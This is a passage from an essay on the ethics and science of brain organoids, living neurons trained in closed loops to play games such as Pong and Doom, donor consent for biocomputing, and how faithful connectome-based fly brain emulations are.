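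The paper also predicts that organoids are unlikely to reach its threshold in the near or medium term, because their size, complexity and blood supply are limited. Cortical organoids lack nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli, and the paper says scientists might one day make an assembloid that joins the two. Sergiu Pașca's group made one in 2025. That assembloid probably feels nothing, but it shows how quickly forecasts in this field can go out of date. Birch and Browning also want governments to prepare before new laws are needed, because laws take years to change. Someone who thinks today's organoids don't feel could still agree that governments should prepare.

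### Patients, mice and insects

People often object that any new limit will delay treatments. Birch and Browning reply that rules on animal research also do this, and few people consider it a good reason to abolish them. A committee can still approve a project whose benefits are large enough. This is a good defence of review, but not of a ban, which would stop even the most valuable project it covered.

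Another objection is that animal-style review would give tissue more protection than insects receive. In Britain a scientist can experiment on bees without a licence, although there is much better evidence that bees can feel than that any organoid can. Requiring a licence for every cortical organoid would be hard to reconcile with that exemption.

Birch agrees that consistency matters, but he regards adult insects as sentience candidates too, so on his view the mistake may be the lack of protection for bees. This reply is plausible, but a government that adopted it would have to decide what to do about laboratories that breed flies by the thousand. A simpler answer is to review only assembloids that contain midbrain tissue or give another specific reason for concern. These would still get more attention than bees, but there would be few of them, and nobody has decades of experience with how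 they behave.

In *The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research* (*Accountability in Research*, August 2026), Huang, Luo and colleagues also look for a course between excessive restriction and complacency. They recommend graded rules that change with the evidence, safeguards in proportion to the risk, and closer coordination between countries. One reason for coordination is "ethics dumping", in which researchers move work to places with weaker rules. If Britain alone required a licence for assembloids with a brainstem, a company could grow them elsewhere and do the analysis in London.

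The paper, which Savulescu co-wrote, discusses the limits of judging organoids by their similarity to something else. The 20-week threshold he proposed with Koplin depended on that kind of comparison.

### Creating consciousness in order to avoid it

*Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* (McKeown, 2023) examines the idea of finding out which organoids are conscious by deliberately creating conscious ones. Researchers would build more and more complex tissue until consciousness appeared, work out which conditions had produced it, and keep all later organoids below that point. This might make a few organoids suffer but would spare many more.

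McKeown rejects the plan because he thinks effective treatments for some brain disorders will require complex assembloids, and some experiments may have to cause stress in tissue that can feel it. Knowing where consciousness begins would not stop researchers from going past that point.

A more basic problem with the plan is that the researchers can't learn when consciousness appears without a way to detect it, which they lack. They could make a conscious organoid, fail to recognise it and go on to make something worse. It would be better to start by improving tests for consciousness on people under anaesthesia, who can say afterward what they experienced.

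McKeown himself proposes continuing the research, accepting that it may create organoids that suffer, and not requiring researchers to stop if this happens. He admits that this puts human welfare first and that others may call it prejudice in favour of our own species. He defends it by comparing it to animal research, where society accepts some suffering for the sake of patients.

But that comparison supports limits that McKeown leaves out, such as pain relief, fixed endpoints and the European ban on most experiments that cause severe, lasting suffering. His example of post-traumatic stress disorder is also a problem. He says that stress hormones in an organoid reveal little because there is no experience for researchers to interpret. But an assembloid that did feel distress couldn't describe it, so its suffering would add nothing to the results unless researchers found some way to read its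 experience.

### Six organoids for two years

Suppose a laboratory wants to study a genetic disorder that disrupts children's sleep. It plans to join organoids modelling the cortex, thalamus, hypothalamus, brainstem, spinal cord and sensory nerves into an assembloid, and to keep it alive for two years. The team hopes the assembloid will develop something like sleep and waking.

If each part were as large as today's larger organoids, the combined tissue would have between 6 and 12 million neurons, compared with about 68 million in a mouse's brain. Scientists at the Asilomar conference said that nothing prevents researchers from joining more than the usual two to four kinds of organoid. Under the current stem cell guidelines, the project would probably need no specialised review.

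| Proposal | Could the laboratory start? | What would happen later? |
|---|---|---|
| Koplin and Savulescu | Yes, under ordinary tissue rules | Animal-style limits once the tissue resembled the brain of a 20-week fetus, probably within the first year |
| Birch and Browning | Only after animal-style review, because the plan includes thalamus and midbrain tissue | The conditions of the approval would apply throughout |
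| Birch | Only after review, because the aim is to create a sentience candidate | Precautions once sleep–wake cycles appeared |
| Niikawa and Sawai | Only on the assumption that the tissue is conscious | The same protection throughout |
| Targeted moratorium | No, unless the team left out the brainstem | The team could apply again when the moratorium ended |
| Design without a brainstem | Yes, with five organoids | The study could no longer show how the brainstem controls sleep |
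| Cambridge paper | Yes | Restrictions if evidence made feeling a real likelihood |
| McKeown | Yes | No duty to stop if the tissue became conscious |

Reviewing the project before it starts seems the most reasonable choice. Including brainstem tissue makes the project risky, but the team cannot study the brainstem's role in sleep without it. A committee could ask the team to grow the five-part version first, then add brainstem tissue to a few assembloids and record their activity continuously.

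The committee would also have to decide in advance what staff should do if regular cycles appeared. Stopping at once would protect the tissue but end the study just as it began to work. The committee might instead allow a fixed number of days of recording, forbid stimulating the sensory nerves during that time, and require the team to end the experiment under anaesthetic.

The team would probably argue that the assembloid could replace mice, so the committee should ask which mouse experiments the team would cancel. Birch points out that the total number of animals used in research has risen drastically since scientists adopted the 3Rs, so a promising alternative may not reduce the number of mice laboratories use.

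## What is owed to living neurons in a virtual environment?

A closed loop lets living neurons affect the electrical pulses they receive next. Researchers use this to train the neurons, sending one kind of signal when the cells respond as intended and another when they don't. If the cells could feel, the second signal might be a punishment. The technique also uses human cells as computer parts, which few of the donors can have expected.

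### How neurons play Pong

The best-known closed loop is DishBrain, which the Australian company Cortical Labs built with university researchers. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, used it to connect neurons to a simplified version of Pong, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. The team spread about 800,000 to a million cells from mouse embryos, or a similar number grown from human stem cells, in a flat layer on a chip with some 26,000 electrodes. The loop then ran as follows:

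1. The computer signalled the ball's position through eight electrodes in a "sensory" area. The choice of electrode showed where the ball was relative to the paddle. The pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball came closer.
2. Other electrodes counted the neurons' spikes in two "motor" regions. More firing in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular pulses together for a tenth of a second.
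4. If the paddle missed, the electrodes delivered pulses at twice the usual voltage, in random places and at random moments, for four seconds. After a pause the ball set off again in a random direction.

The game's ball and paddle existed only in software, and the culture received only a pattern of pulses at eight points. The researchers had fixed the motor regions in advance, regardless of how the cells in each culture had connected, so a culture could play well only if its activity changed.

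The main results come from 399 twenty-minute sessions. For comparison, the team also ran the game with chips that held only nutrient fluid, with living cultures that received no information about the ball, and with a simulated player that moved at random. Only the mouse and human cultures that received the full signals improved, with longer rallies in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five.

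The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Kagan and colleagues mainly report how large it was relative to the variation between sessions, with t-values of 10.44 for the human cultures and 6.15 for the mouse cultures. Scientists usually treat values above about 2 as significant, so the effect is unlikely to be chance, but with this many sessions even a small gain can produce a large t-value. The team counted any rally of more than three hits as "long", which suggests that the standard of play was low. The human cultures also started out worse than the chips without cells, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. It is also unclear whether the learning lasted, because the cultures seemed to start over at each session.

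A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested which part of the feedback mattered.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Brief regular pulses | Random pulses, then a restart | Rallies grew longer |
| Silent | No special signal | Silence for the same time, then a restart | No clear growth, but longer rallies than without feedback by the end |
| No feedback | No special signal | The ball bounced off the wall and play continued | No growth |

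Information about the ball was therefore not enough. The cultures improved only when their own activity made a difference to what they received.

### Why random pulses might teach anything

The team chose these signals to test the *free energy principle*, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. The theory holds that any system that keeps itself separate from its surroundings acts to make its input predictable. It defines the "surprise" of an input as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the system's internal model gives that input. An input that the model treats as certain has a surprise of zero, and an unlikely one has a high surprise. A system usually can't calculate surprise directly, but it can calculate its *variational free energy*, which is never lower than the surprise, so reducing free energy limits surprise.

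A system can reduce its surprise by improving its model until its predictions fit the input, or by acting so that the input fits its predictions. No model can predict random pulses, so a culture can only reduce its surprise by moving the paddle in ways that prevent them. On this account, the neurons have no interest in winning at Pong. Their activity settles into whatever pattern brings regular input, and the researchers have set up the game so that good play brings it.

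To test the idea, Kagan and colleagues measured the entropy of the neurons' firing, which is roughly how hard it is to predict whether a spike will occur at a given moment. Entropy rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted. But it rose even more after silence, from which the cultures learned less. The team calls its results supportive but not conclusive, and mentions a simpler explanation in which regular pulses stabilise the connections that have just produced a hit and random pulses disrupt those that have just produced a miss. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, which doesn't require the cultures to have any model of their world.

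### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title claims that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A heating system that learns when a family comes home arguably meets that definition.

Thirty scientists (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) replied in the same journal with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. They wrote that many scientists had reacted badly to the original paper and were right to do so. They objected mainly to the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour.

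Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a "deflationary" sense. Writers on the free energy principle give technical meanings to everyday words such as "surprise" and "belief", and the team had used "sentience" in the same way. They also noted that researchers have proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They did not withdraw the word "sentience", but they conceded that their introduction had not cited earlier work that Balci and colleagues pointed out, that papers should include glossaries until the field agrees on its terms, and that misunderstandings should not fuel ethical debates.

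The reply is correct that the published paper defined "sentience", but most people who see a title never read the definition, and they will take the word to mean feeling. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, avoids the word because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. The Pong study offers evidence that the neurons were responsive, but no evidence that they had such experiences.

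### From one game to a rented service

Cortical Labs has since turned DishBrain into a commercial product, the CL1. Each unit holds about 800,000 human neurons on a chip with 64 electrodes, according to *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), and customers can send pulses to the neurons and read their spikes over the internet. Notebookcheck lists remote access at 300 dollars per unit a week. Cortical Labs says about 40 customers own a CL1 or pay to use one and 4,000 more are waiting, as Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri* reports. The company runs 120 units in Melbourne. In August 2026 the National University of Singapore received another 20, the first installation outside Australia, according to Chip.pl's *Żywe neurony zamiast czystego krzemu. Pierwsze poza Australią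 biologiczne centrum danych* (2026).

The company has also shown a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom. An independent programmer turned the game's video into patterns of stimulation, and certain firing patterns made the character move or shoot. Tom's Hardware's *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom* quotes Brett Kagan, who led the Pong study, as saying the neurons are learning but are "absolutely not" champions. The demonstration is much weaker evidence of learning than the Pong study, which compared living cultures with several controls.

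In a more informative experiment, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, connected 26 cultures to a simulated agent that searched for food on a six-by-six grid (*Embodied Neurocomputation*). The frequency of the pulses sent to each culture indicated whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The agent turned left, turned right or moved forward depending on which of three regions on the chip fired most relative to its usual level. The team tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as the strength and frequency of the pulses, over more than 4,000 hours.

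Twelve of the nearly 1,300 combinations led to consistent learning. With these, the cultures scored between 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as a recording of neurons firing spontaneously, and about a fifth more than a deep Q-network, a standard program that learns by trial and error. The program was at a disadvantage, because each had only 150 moves in which to learn and programs of this kind usually need many thousands. Some of the 12 combinations could have succeeded by chance, but the team repeated the promising ones and found similar learning in other cultures, while chips without neurons showed almost none. Some cultures did better from the third round onward, but Zhou and colleagues decline to call this "memory" because they have not yet defined the term. Their wording is more careful than that of the 2022 paper.

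At the University of Tokyo, Yoshiho Ikeuchi's group studied organoids that had no way to influence their input. Starr's *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (2026) describes how the group put one, two or three organoids on a chip and left them for over two weeks to form connections. The group then stimulated two places on each chip 100 times a day for two weeks, and used a machine-learning program to identify which place had received the pulse from activity elsewhere on the chip. At first the program did no better than chance, because the researchers had chosen places with similar responses. By the end it could distinguish the pulses in the trios, but not in the single organoids or the pairs. The trios' responses had also become faster and more stable.

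The organoids received no signal for success or failure, but the trios still changed in a useful way. So the fact that tissue "learns" doesn't show that anything in the training was pleasant or unpleasant.

Customers who rent a CL1 or use FinalSpark's organoids remotely, as the Bristol team did for its Braille study, never have to see the cells. Some CL1 users are individuals who don't belong to a laboratory, and they may have no ethics committee to consult.

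### Is the signal after a miss a punishment?

Psychologists call a consequence a punishment if it makes an animal less likely to repeat what it has just done. The random pulses in DishBrain come close to meeting this definition. In the ordinary sense a punishment must also be unpleasant, and the Pong results don't show that the pulses were. The neurons received extra pulses after both hits and misses, and the two signals differed in regularity, strength and length. *Playing Brains*, an ethical analysis of DishBrain, describes the feedback as providing or withholding stimulation, which might wrongly suggest that the neurons were stimulated only as a reward for playing well.

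Zhou and colleagues use more neutral terms, calling one kind of feedback "reinforcing" and the other "plasticity inducing". They define a favourable outcome from the designer's point of view. Although a painful signal would be harmful under any name, these terms fit the evidence better than "reward" and "punishment".

Random pulses may change a culture's behaviour by breaking up its pattern of activity until it reaches one that the researchers leave alone. Similarly, if someone shakes a tray of marbles until they settle into a set of dents, an observer could say that the marbles had learned to avoid being shaken, though nothing about the shaking is unpleasant for them. The deep Q-network also changes its behaviour after a low score, and few people think it finds the score unpleasant.

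The pulses don't seem to injure the cells either. In early tests, Kagan and colleagues exposed cultures to up to 3,000 millivolts, twenty times the strength of the signal after a miss, for as long as an hour, and found no significant change in the cultures' spontaneous activity afterward. The cells could not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half, probably because the cultures warmed up and lost water.

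None of this proves that the signal feels like nothing, since a harmless electric shock can still hurt a person. Better evidence would require experiments designed for the purpose. The simplest would separate the strength of the pulses from their randomness, which DishBrain combined. Researchers could follow misses with strong but regular pulses in some sessions and weak but random ones in others. If the cultures learned only from the weak, random pulses, that would support the idea that unpredictability drives the learning and count against the suspicion that the neurons are responding to something like a painful shock.

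A second experiment could look for effects outside the game, adapting the test suggested earlier for the assembloid that models a pain pathway. If a series of misses changed a culture's responses to unrelated pulses for hours, and a drug that relieves distress in people reversed the change, there would be some reason to worry. If the effect was limited to the connections that control the paddle, the signal would look much more like an ordinary input.

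The strongest evidence would be a trade-off like the one bumblebees made between heat and sweeter food. But such a test is hard to design for a layer of neurons, because nobody knows of anything the neurons want. FinalSpark's founders reported in 2024 that their platform can release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, when light shines on the tissue. In a brain, dopamine acts on circuits that govern what an animal seeks. It may strengthen connections in a dish, but that doesn't mean the neurons want it. The difficulty of finding anything they want is a reason to doubt that today's cultures can suffer, since suffering normally involves having something to lose.

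A laboratory can often avoid the question. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) contrasts feedback training with *reservoir computing*, in which researchers leave the neurons untrained and train only a program that interprets their activity. The Braille study used this method, and Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln has used it to make a CL1 play the racing game Mario Kart. A member of the group told Yeni Akit that training the neurons for the whole task could take days, whereas the reservoir method takes minutes. If so, a committee could treat the reservoir method as a refinement under the 3Rs that also saves time. The method would not suit studies of how neurons learn from feedback, for which the random signal is probably acceptable on present evidence.

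### Does it matter that the purpose is computing?

If the neurons can't be harmed, there is no harm to weigh against the benefits, and it is acceptable to use them to play Doom for fun. The purpose matters once there is a realistic chance of harm. A committee would then ask what the experiment is for and whether another method could achieve the same purpose.

Computing does badly on the second question. An ordinary computer can play Pong, steer an agent around a small grid and recognise Braille without living tissue, and it usually does these things better. Supporters of biocomputers say that neurons use far less energy and learn from fewer examples. These would be real benefits, but they are mostly unproven. Chip.pl notes that the developers have not given exact power figures, and Techno-Science's *A robot dog guided by living human neurons* points out that nobody has yet shown such advantages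 in real-world use. The machines also need conventional electronics and life support for the cells.

Medical uses are easier to justify. According to diyhpl.us' *Brain cells in an in vitro dish as an information processing device*, an account of a talk about this research, the epilepsy drug carbamazepine restored learning in cultures that modelled the disease. A silicon chip could not have shown this, because the question was how living neurons respond. A game of Pong can therefore have a medical use. Because the same device can screen drugs or steer a robot, it would make little sense to have one rule for Cortical Labs and another for a hospital. The committee should consider the purpose of each study.

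European animal law already takes this approach. The Directive permits procedures on animals only for listed purposes, including basic research, the prevention and treatment of disease, and some kinds of teaching. Research into how neurons process information would count as basic research, but selling computing power would be hard to fit under any listed purpose. People do use animals for much less important things than computing, such as sport and cheap food, but this may show only that those uses need a better defence.

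Scale also matters. A drug study ends when the researchers have their answer, but a successful computer would run for as long as customers paid for it, and its owner would build more. A small chance of mild harm might be acceptable in 26 cultures but much harder to justify in a data centre with a million. Customers would also prefer tissue that learned more and remembered for longer, which many medical studies don't need.

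### What the donors agreed to

Donors can have a complaint whether or not the neurons feel anything. In July 2026, researchers argued in *Nature* that most of the cells in biocomputers come from people who gave them for medical or biological research. Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* reports that they think broad consent, in which a donor agrees to future biomedical research without knowing the details, may not be enough for computing. Studies have found that some donors are particularly uneasy about brain organoids, more so when companies are involved. In a Japanese survey, 36% of participants declined broad consent when they learned that their cells might become brain organoids.

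The *Nature* authors recommend independent committees for biocomputing research, and three ways of obtaining cells, in order of preference:

1. Researchers should create new stem cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing.
2. If that isn't possible, they should go back to earlier donors and ask for fresh consent.
3. Only if neither is feasible should an independent ethics committee decide whether researchers may use the existing cells.

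From 1990, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University who were looking for causes of the tribe's high rate of diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples into the Americas. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood. The consent form had used broad wording about the causes of medical and behavioural disorders, so the university could claim that the donors had agreed to more than diabetes research. The donors said that nobody had explained this to them.

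In both cases a consent form may permit a use that the donor never imagined, and people who find this out afterward may stop trusting researchers. But the comparison is weaker in another respect, because the Havasupai studies produced information about the donors and their community, some of it stigmatising, while a cell line that plays Pong reveals little about the person it came from. The donor could object to having contributed to a project she dislikes. Her interest in avoiding that is real but smaller, and it doesn't show that every past use of broad consent was wrong.

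DishBrain shows how difficult the second option can be. Kagan and colleagues grew their human neurons from two cell lines that came from the foreskins of newborn boys. The donors were too young to consent, so any permission must have come from someone else, presumably their parents. Tracing the donors now might be impossible if the records no longer link the cells to a name.

The first option is much easier than it may seem, because a stem cell line can keep dividing indefinitely and a handful of willing donors could supply a whole industry. Requiring explicit consent for new commercial products would therefore cost companies little and hardly delay the research, which is a strong argument for doing so. There should be an exception for studies that need cells from people with a rare disease, and perhaps for those that must repeat earlier work with the same line. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics'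 *Neural Organoids Ethical and Governance considerations* is less strict, in that it does not reject broad consent but says donors must have enough information when they give it. That seems sufficient for medical research on organoids, provided the consent form mentions brain tissue.

A donor can decide what others may do with her cells, but if tissue grown from them ever became able to suffer, even her explicit consent would not make that suffering acceptable.

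### A distraction from present problems?

Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, argue that speculation about conscious organoids often overshadows the benefits of the research and its more immediate risks. They would rather discuss the use of AI to plan organoid experiments, interpret the data or control the stimulation, and how the results might affect the treatment of patients. If an AI model misread an organoid's activity and a company chose a drug on that basis, the drug could harm the people who took it. According to The Scientist's *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation*, Hank Greely also considers donor consent and animal welfare more urgent for now than pain in organoids.

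Harris and colleagues are right that, for now, donors' wishes matter more than the possible welfare of the cultures. There is good evidence that donors care how scientists use their cells, but none that a culture minds losing at Pong. Ethicists share the blame for the speculation with the scientists who ran the Pong experiment, who put "sentience" in their paper's title.

The argument is weaker as a reason to set aside the question of whether the neurons can feel. A committee that checks a consent form can ask about the feedback signal at the same meeting. It would also be easier to agree on limits now than after hundreds of companies depend on one way of training neurons.

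The use of AI to control stimulation in a closed loop, which Harris and colleagues raise, belongs to both debates. In the Honda experiment, software automatically applied the settings for each culture, within ranges the researchers had fixed. They allowed currents of 1 to 2.5 microamperes, and the strongest gave the best results. A program that could search more widely would keep raising the current as long as the score improved, because the score includes no penalty for stronger currents. The researchers therefore have to set the upper limit, and a committee can ask how they chose it.

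## How faithful are today's emulated brains?

A closed loop can also run without any living cells. In March 2026 a company connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated fly body and announced that it had uploaded an animal. In September hobbyists used another simulated fly brain to play Doom. Both projects use models based on a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, so how closely they resemble a fly depends on what came from the map and what people added.

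### From slices to a simulation

FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, was built from 21 million images of one female's brain (Neuroscience News, *First Full Brain Map of Adult Fruit Fly Created*). Correcting the software's tracing by hand took about 33 person-years for the first version (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

The result is a very large table in which each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another. The count doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the second neuron. That depends largely on the neurotransmitter, the chemical the first neuron releases. The images don't label these chemicals, so a machine-learning program predicts them from the appearance of each synapse.

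In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working simulation. They treated every neuron as either wholly excitatory or wholly inhibitory. About 55% of the fly's neurons probably release acetylcholine, which is excitatory, and 38% release GABA or glutamate, which the team assumed were inhibitory. The other 7% release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. In a living brain these often adjust how other neurons behave, but the model treats them as excitatory.

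Assuming that glutamate inhibits neurons was risky, because in flies it can also excite them. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in one test rose from 1% to 16%.

### One equation for every neuron

The model gives all 127,400 neurons the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" dynamics. A neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. For neuron *i*, the rules are:

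```
dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T_m
dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ
gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ   each time neuron j fires
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vᵢ | Voltage across the neuron's membrane | Changes over time |
| V_rest | Voltage of an undisturbed neuron | −52 millivolts |
| gᵢ | Recent input that has not yet faded | Changes over time |
| T_m | How slowly the voltage responds | 20 milliseconds |
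| τ | How slowly the input fades | 5 milliseconds |
| wⱼᵢ | Effect of one spike in neuron *j* on neuron *i* | Number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts, negative if *j* is inhibitory |

If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches other neurons after 1.8 milliseconds.

Suppose neuron *j* excites neuron *i* through 100 synapses. One spike adds 27.5 millivolts to gᵢ. But the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, so the voltage peaks at only about 4.3 millivolts above rest, about nine milliseconds after the signal arrives. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so neuron *i* does not fire. A second spike a few milliseconds after the first would make it fire.

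The team took all these values from earlier research except the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. It chose that number so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would produce about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

### What the model leaves out

Shiu and colleagues' model leaves out the shape of each neuron, the different speeds of its receptors and the direct electrical connections between some neurons. It also omits neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act over long distances. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it. In a living brain, many neurons fire all the time, and other neurons control them by reducing that activity. The model can't reproduce this, because inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

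The simulated brain also has no hormones or internal states, so it can't be hungry or sleepy. Its connections never change, so it can't learn. It contains only neurons, without the glia that nourish and regulate them in a real brain. If feelings such as hunger are how an animal senses its own needs, as one of the theories described earlier holds, the model lacks what produces them.

### How accurate were its predictions?

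When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every simulation, but it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations after they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The fly's actual wiring therefore mattered, which is encouraging for efforts to learn how a brain works from a map of its wiring.

The largest comparison with living flies involved 106 types of neuron. For each type, the researchers bred flies in which those neurons responded to light, fixed ten of the flies to glass slides, and shone a red laser on them. The model had predicted that activating 11 of the types would make the proboscis lift, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 made the proboscis lift.

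The model also made new predictions about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had suggested attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, these neurons suppressed feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Some press reports give 95% instead. The paper reports no such overall figure, but the number may come from the laser experiment alone, in which 101 of 106 predictions (about 95%) were correct.

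Even the 91% figure slightly overstates how well the model predicts. Most types of neuron in the laser experiment had no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been correct for 87% of them. Without that experiment, the overall accuracy falls to 84%. The predictions also concern only two small systems, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae. Even at the strongest sugar signal, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons fired. The result is impressive for such a simple model, but it doesn't show how much of a fly's brain the model reproduces accurately.

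### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco that employs Philip Shiu, gave this brain model a body. It used NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints, which other scientists had built from an X-ray scan. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae and then eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the loop that connects the brain model to the virtual body. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then converts the activity of a few chosen neurons into commands for the body, whose movements change what the fly senses next.

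| What the viewer sees | What came from the connectome model | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking towards food | Activity in a few neurons set the speed and direction | A controller, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs |
| Cleaning the antennae | Signals from virtual dust reached neurons that trigger grooming | A controller carried out the movements |
| Eating | Signals from virtual sugar reached MN9 | A rule converted MN9's activity into feeding |
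| Flickering activity in the visual system | Very little effect on behaviour | A separate model of fly vision supplied the activity |

A living fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon used a handful of them and did not simulate the cord. Its engineers also set by hand how strongly each chosen neuron affected the body. Eon admits all this in the post and says that the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

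The company's first announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, was much bolder, calling the program "a real uploaded animal" (Andregg, 2026). Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from four ingredients: the connections, their weights, the map of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the simple equation. But that score is for the brain model without a body. Eon's technical post reports no comparable test of the embodied fly, and the four ingredients don't include the controllers that moved its legs.

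Andregg mentioned some limits, including that the fly could not form long-term memories. He also said that nobody knows what the fly experiences and that Eon wants to give it a rich environment. He deserves credit for taking seriously the possibility that it has experiences, but his claim that the program is an animal needed far better evidence.

### The case against calling it an upload

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body already programmed to walk and groom can hide the failures of the brain that controls it. A random signal, or another animal's brain, could produce movements that look like a fly's. The virtual world was also so simple that only one action may have made sense at each moment.

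The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose a programmer replaced the connectome with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. The body's original developers had already shown similar behaviour without any connectome.

Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. The essay argues that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as is any other model that uses a wiring diagram. The idea of degrees is reasonable, since an emulation could reproduce some parts of a brain better than others, but a developer who uses it has to say which parts the program reproduces and how anyone could check. Eon says it is drafting a framework for this. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome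 models*, that the result was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington then showed how misleading a lifelike body can be. In *The digital sphinx*, the group connected a virtual fly body to a model of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 neurons.

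The researchers fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, paired at random. They left the worm's wiring fixed and trained a separate artificial neural network to convert the activity of its motor neurons into leg movements. They used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, and scored the movements by how closely they matched recordings of walking flies. The resulting walk was very realistic, but all the learning took place in the added network, so the walk is no evidence of how a fly's brain controls its legs.

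The paper's referees supported the warning but found gaps in the experiment. One wanted the group to test its claim that a randomly connected network would do just as well as the worm's. Another pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have contributed a useful rhythm to the walking. It might be much harder to make those circuits steer by sight.

The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning too, but Eon's own account describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. Eon chose neurons known to affect turning, walking or feeding in real flies, which is better than pairing them at random. Shiu's shuffling test suggests that scrambling the connections would stop Eon's fly from eating, because MN9 would hardly ever fire. The connectome probably matters in Eon's demonstration, mainly by switching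 behaviors on and off.

Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy. If a virtual fly recoiled from a flame, the movement might come entirely from a controller trained on videos of flies. The Carboncopies Foundation would look inside the simulation instead. For example, real flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. A faithful emulation should reproduce this without anyone programming it in. It should also change its behaviour as its internal state changes, and carry the memories of the individual fly it came from.

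### September 2026: a fly plays Doom

On 3 September 2026, Google and its partners released version 1.0 of the male fly map. An earlier version had been public since October 2025, according to Janelia, the American research campus that led the project. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes a map that, unlike FlyWire, includes the nerve cord. A simulation can therefore, in principle, follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that move the legs.

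Within days, programmers had connected models based on the map to video games. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) quotes the Princeton scientist Arie Matsliah as saying that the release coincided with a large improvement in AI coding tools, which let people build simulations from a few simple prompts. One developer taught a simulated fly to park a car after hundreds of failed attempts. Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put one into Minecraft, where its simulated neurons influence how it flies, grooms and looks for food. 虎嗅网's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), a Chinese report, says that the developers described such flies as calculations based on biological data, not as copied minds.

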